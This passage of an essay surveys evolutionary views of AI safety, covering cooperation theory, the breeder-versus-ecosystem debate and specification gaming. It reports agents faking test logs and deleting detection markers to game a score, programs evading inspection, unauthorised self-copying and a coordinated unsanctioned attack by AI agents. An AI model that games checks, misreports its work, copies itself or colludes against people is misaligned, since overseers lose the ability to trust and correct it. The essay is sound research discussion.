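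*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), by Thomas Doctor, Michael Levin and colleagues, connects intelligence with care more directly. It treats care as a concern to relieve stress, roughly the gap between how things are and how they should be. A cell deals only with its own stress, while a person can be troubled by a famine on another continent. On this account, a system's "radius of care" widens with its intelligence, because a system that can pursue larger goals has more to be concerned about. The paper suggests building AI around the Bodhisattva's vow, a Buddhist commitment to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient beings.

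The radius measures how far a system's concerns extend, but not whether they are good for whoever falls inside it. A fishing company may track shoals across an ocean and plan catches years ahead, but its concern with fish doesn't benefit them. The vow would supply the missing concern for others' welfare, but it is a particular goal that someone has to adopt or build in, so a designer who needs it can't be relying on intelligence alone to produce compassion.

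### Why competence leaves the goal open

Yudkowsky argued in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) that people tend to imagine AI with human motives. Selfishness, resentment and the urge to dominate evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce, so a designed mind need not have them. It need not have kindness either, for the same reason. In one of his examples, an AI whose only task is to prove a mathematical conjecture converts the solar system into computers to work on the proof. The AI is not hostile to people, but its goal gives it no reason to spare them.

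The argument also applies to self-organizing systems, which settle into whichever attractors their rules produce. Human welfare usually plays no part in those rules. A tumour, for example, recruits blood vessels and coordinates its growth, but this order harms the body it lives in. Order will benefit people only if someone specifies that it should or some process selects for it.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics in Brussels, argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because both are present in the text they learn from. He adds that an intelligence without values couldn't function, since it would have no way to tell which of countless possibilities deserve attention. He therefore rejects the idea that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

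He is probably right that a working mind needs some way to judge relevance. But a mind could judge relevance well while pursuing a harmful goal, as competent criminals do. Language models get the values he describes from designed training on human writing, which a system that evolved from random programs would not have.

Heylighen's account of where selfish drives come from gives more reason to worry about self-organizing and evolving systems than about language models. Living things constantly have to rebuild themselves or die. Natural selection has given them internal signals that something threatens their survival, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, which makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen thinks language models lack a drive to preserve themselves because they produce answers for people and don't have to keep themselves going. Yet Pezzulo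 and Levin recommend this kind of autonomy as a route to better machine intelligence, and Masumori's agents "die" when they run out of money for computation. If Heylighen is right, making AI more lifelike in this way would remove one of his main reasons for thinking it safe.

### When evolution produces cooperation

Evolution can produce helpful behaviour as well as selfish drives, and biologists know a good deal about when it does. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton published a condition for the spread of a variant that makes its bearer help others:

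r · b > c

The cost to the helper, c, and the benefit to the recipient, b, are both counted in offspring. The relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same variant. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings. Suppose a bird's alarm call leaves the caller with one fewer offspring on average and a neighbour with three more. If the neighbour is a full sibling, r · b is 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so calling spreads. If the neighbour is a half-sibling, r · b is 0.75, and selection removes the habit. Hamilton later derived the rule again from the Price equation.

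Kinship is one of five mechanisms that the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak compared in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006). In a population where everyone meets everyone else at random and none of these mechanisms operates, those who never help do better and take over. Each mechanism changes that result under a simple condition, shown here with the bird's figures of b = 3 and c = 1:

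| Mechanism | Condition | When b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | r > c/b | Relatedness above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity | w > c/b | A chance above 1/3 of meeting the same partner again |
| Indirect reciprocity | q > c/b | A chance above 1/3 of knowing the other's reputation |
| Network reciprocity | b/c > k | Fewer than 3 neighbours each, on average |
| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m | Groups with fewer than twice as many members (n) as there are groups (m) |

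The formulas come from simplified models, but they indicate what cooperation depends on. Kin selection would tend to make machines cooperate with one another. Two copies of the same program share every variant, so their relatedness, r, is 1, and selection favours any help that increases the recipient's reproduction more than it reduces the helper's. A human carries none of the program's variants, so kin selection would not favour programs that help people.

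Repeated interaction looks more promising, because people and AI systems already interact every day. But direct reciprocity works only while each side can withhold something the other needs. A program that depends on people for electricity and hardware has a reason to keep them satisfied. It would lose that reason if it could get both by itself.

Reputation can sustain cooperation even between strangers, but it is fragile. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) explain in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* that a population of people who help only those with a good record can keep out free riders. However, it can't keep out people who help everyone, because they do equally well. If these indiscriminate helpers become common, free riders go unpunished and can invade. The stable norms let people refuse to help someone with a bad reputation without damaging their own reputation. Machines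 add a further difficulty because a reputation has to belong to someone, and a program can be copied, altered and renamed. People may also be unable to tell what a program did or why.

The other two mechanisms need a suitable population structure. Network reciprocity works when individuals interact with only a few neighbours, but software can easily contact almost anyone. Group selection could favour machines that help people if humans and machines lived in mixed groups that succeeded or failed together. Companies are somewhat like such groups, but a company might also do better by replacing its people with machines.

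People and machines could also come to share a reproductive fate, as mitochondria and their host cells do. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) considers two ways this might happen. Reproducing AI lineages could enter lasting associations with humans, or parents could pass AI systems to their children as part of what a child needs to develop. AI that doesn't reproduce could influence human evolution without becoming part of a combined individual. Rainey's comparison with cancers that spread between animals suggests another possible outcome, since those cancers began as parts of a body and became separate populations that live at the expense of their hosts.

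### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* (April 2026) examines when AI itself might begin to evolve by natural selection. Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, wrote it with Luc Steels, who founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Eörs Szathmáry, who helped develop the modern account of major evolutionary transitions. They distinguish two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as they do when a program evolves better prompts for a language model. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from the environment, as it did for Tierra's parasites.

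They fear that breeding AI systems could turn into an ecosystem outside human control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose internal settings are public, and may select for going viral or getting past filters, whatever the original developer wanted. If AI systems then began to reproduce outside human control, attempts to remove them would favour whichever ones were hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. None of this requires human-level intelligence, since viruses evolve without it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute that publicized the paper, reports that the team wants AI reproduction to stay under "absolute and complete" central control.

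The Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry responded in a July 2026 commentary condensed from a longer essay. He accepts that AI reproducing freely in the wild would be dangerous, but denies that this is close. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that AI is domesticated, since companies, customers and regulators all want obedient and helpful systems, and developers retrain models that misbehave. He also argues that selection isn't blind just because many people are doing the selecting. Thousands of people with different tastes bred the varieties of dog, and similar disagreements among the people selecting AI make it less likely that all AI would evolve in the same direction.

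Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition between companies would favour selfish AI, because AI systems meet the basic conditions for natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet those conditions too, and that what evolves depends on which traits lead to reproduction and on who controls reproduction. They would expect selfishness if AI had to compete and reproduce without supervision, and they agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger.

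Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers select cows for milk and sheep for wool, which has little effect on whether the animals can escape control. Developers select AI for intelligence, which is the advantage that lets humans control animals. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it is weak evidence about a system that can write software and use the internet, even if, as Boudry says, neither wants to escape.

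In *Reply to Boudry*, published the same month, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that even careful breeding can go wrong. Developers judge complex systems mainly by how they behave in tests, which can miss rare disasters. For example, if a system fails badly once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 uses will find no failure about 90% of the time, but a million uses a day would produce about ten failures daily. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission, though they say this ability did not come from evolution.

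Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, points out that dog breeders never understood genetics either and also had to judge by behaviour. That is true, but one badly bred dog can do only limited damage. His argument about deception is stronger. A moth whose wings imitate an owl's eyes deceives birds, which helps its genes spread, whereas a language model usually gains nothing from producing a false statement. Boudry concludes that today's models only appear to deceive, a behaviour they learned from human writing.

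This distinction helps predict whether deception will spread through a population, but it matters less to the person deceived. Boudry accepts that an AI that imitates deceptive people can be worrying. A friendly system must not mislead people in ways that harm them, whether or not it benefits from doing so.

The two sides agree on much of the policy. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, though he expects that some will eventually get loose and that domesticated AI will help hunt them down. He compares the likely result to the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither has won for good. His opponents put more weight on what could happen if that comparison is wrong.

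They also need some way to tell the two scenarios apart in practice. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking a system for five properties:

- It can create new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something produces variation in them.
- Rewards, markets or survival determine which versions continue.
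- The system has access to the outside world, for instance through a browser or cloud services.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, together with the software around it, has the first four. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry calls it breeding, because people chose its benchmarks. It is already an evolving system by Rana and Singh's list, and it isn't a dangerous one mainly because it runs in a restricted environment.

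### How evolving systems exploit their scores

Domestication protects people only if breeders get the traits they intend to select. Experiments with evolving programs show that selection often produces something else. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected cases from researchers in the field. When Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that moved quickly, some grew tall and reached high speeds by falling over. Another project used evolution to repair a faulty sorting function. One repair made the function return an empty list, which counted as sorted because it had no items out of order.

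The most disturbing case comes from Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, whose work Rainey (2023) also discusses as a warning about AI. To stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, Ofria tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that copied faster than their parents. After a while the population sped up anyway. The organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received inputs that occurred only in the test. Ofria then gave the test the same kinds of inputs as the main environment. Some organisms evolved to use their speed-improving abilities only part of the time, so some of them passed the test by chance.

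These organisms were short programs that could not have understood that anyone was testing them. The test removed those that copied quickly while it was running and left those that did so only at other times. Selection can therefore produce behaviour that defeats an inspection without any intention to deceive. Lehman and Clune's team collected its stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often such things happen.

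Something similar happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues noticed that its agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they had never run, and produced false logs showing that the tests had passed. The team asked the system to correct this and scored the agents with an automatic check that relied on special markers in the logs. One agent removed the markers, despite instructions not to, and got a perfect score because the check could no longer detect the false claims. The false logs came from the language model, but a search that trusted the score would have kept this agent as a parent. Zhang and colleagues caught the change by inspecting the record of each agent's modifications.

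A breeder may also get an unwanted trait when no agent is exploiting anything. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) describes populations of 20 agents that had to solve arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When agents ran out of money, new ones replaced them, using altered copies of successful agents' prompts.

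One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. The other market ignored accuracy and charged one unit for each token, or piece of text, that an agent produced. The agents never learned the payment rules or their results. After 25 rounds, the averages over ten runs were as follows:

| Market | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
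|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The second market rewarded only brevity, and accuracy collapsed because the model calculates better when it writes out its working. Prompts in the final rounds included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving prompt descended from a single founder. The populations without payments either didn't change or changed in the opposite direction, so a bias in how prompts were rewritten can't explain the collapse.

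Pilgrim and colleagues designed a simple market and chose a task where they knew that accuracy and length were connected. Their agents became useless rather than hostile, and a customer who checked the answers would have noticed. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict Boudry's prediction that a drive for dominance would take thousands of generations of blind selection. But it undermines the broader claim that people who set the terms of selection will get the traits they want. A rule about cost was enough to change a trait that wasn't part of the rule, and businesses that pay for AI by the token have the same incentive.

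In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how to divide computing power among them. He treats a system's share of computing power as its fitness. Fitness does not necessarily rise in this model, because a successful system may design poor successors. But it approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of successors identical to itself.

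Now suppose that a system gains fitness both from real ability and from deceiving the people who evaluate it:

fitness = ability + deception

A system that scores 10 for ability and 0 for deception loses to one that scores 9 and 3, and both lose to one that scores 10 and 3. The population therefore evolves towards both high ability and high deception, and rewarding ability more accurately doesn't remove the advantage of deceiving. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgment. That would remove the reward for flattering a judge, but an objective score helps only if the system can't raise it without doing the work. Ofria's test and the check on the Darwin Gödel Machine were both automatic, and both failed.

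### Cooperation among language-model agents

Agents built on language models start with habits learned from people, so they might cooperate more readily than programs that evolve from nothing. Vallinder and Hughes tested this with a game in which a player can give money to a partner, who receives twice the amount given. Twelve agents played twelve rounds, paired so that no agent could repay another directly, and they could see how their partners had recently treated others. The richer half survived into the next generation, joined by six new agents that read the survivors' strategies before forming their own. This process continued for ten generations.

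The outcome depended on the model and also varied between runs of the same model. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to give generously and developed increasingly elaborate ways to punish free riders. Gemini 1.5 Flash did less well, and GPT-4o agents became more distrustful. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that new agents tended to write more cooperative strategies for reasons unrelated to selection, so Pilgrim and colleagues added populations without payments. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) also objects that the game has a fixed end, so purely self-interested players who reason correctly should never give. This objection is weakened by the fact that the agents did not know when the game would end.

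*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four newer models in a different game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each model wrote strategies meant to have an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and the strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds. A simulated population of 12 agents then evolved, with higher scorers more likely to be copied, until one attitude took over.

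When the three attitudes began in equal numbers, the aggressive one took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and how it was prompted, compared with 33% expected by chance. The other two mostly lost this advantage when aggressive agents began with eight of the twelve places and one move in ten went wrong at random. Aggression then won 52% to 77% of runs, compared with 67% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model in this study, although the OpenAI model had come last in the earlier one. The games differ too much to show that OpenAI's models have become more cooperative. Zúñiga Bolívar also notes that another team found worse outcomes with newer models in populations of hundreds.

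Nowak's conditions explain part of this pattern. In a match of 1,000 rounds, players are almost certain to meet again, so direct reciprocity strongly favours cooperation regardless of the model. Errors make it harder to tell a hostile partner from an unlucky one. In a one-round game, the support from reciprocity disappears, and *CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation, reports that recent models consistently defect. Binding contracts and neutral mediators worked best among the remedies it compares. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, cooperation among 50 GPT-4o agents lasted 100 generations, but its stability depended heavily on who was connected to whom.

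Some groups of LLM agents cooperate with very little prompting. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave groups of three agents a way to exchange messages and a shared text store whose contents decayed over time. The agents began to cooperate and found ways to manage the store, though nobody had designed a system for them. This is a good example of self-organization in the ordinary sense. But the agents drew on a model trained on human writing, so we can't infer from this experiment how unrelated minds would behave.

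Agents can cooperate with each other and still be unfriendly to people. Vallinder and Hughes point out that we would not want AI agents to collude against humans, and every mechanism in Nowak's table could support such collusion just as well as it supports generosity. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had coordinated an unsanctioned attack on another company in July.

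### Open-ended invention and predictability

Open-ended systems make all of this harder, because people value them for producing unexpected results. Adrien Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman described the problem in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020). An ordinary AI system has a fixed task, so its builders can at least ask whether it does that task safely. An open-ended one may create new tasks, agents and ways of learning, and rules written for its early products may not cover later ones. Tighter control would make the system safer, but it might also remove the steps that lead to its best inventions.

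In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025), Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues argue that researchers should study the risks of open-ended systems while developing them, because the systems could become less predictable and harder to control as they keep changing. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) similarly warns that the goals of agents that retrain themselves may drift from what people originally intended.

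Under the definition that Hughes and colleagues proposed, an open-ended system must keep producing things that are harder to predict, so a safety inspector who approves the system today can't assume that the approval covers next year's products. But the definition also requires that continued observation make the products easier to predict, so inspectors who kept watching could improve their predictions, as long as they had time to learn from each product before it caused harm.

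They would also not need to predict everything. AlphaGo's moves were surprising, but anyone could predict that it would only place stones on a board. An inventive system can be safe if its surroundings limit what its inventions can do, which is why people run such programs in isolation. However, the simulated courses that kept POET's walkers harmless also limited what POET could invent.
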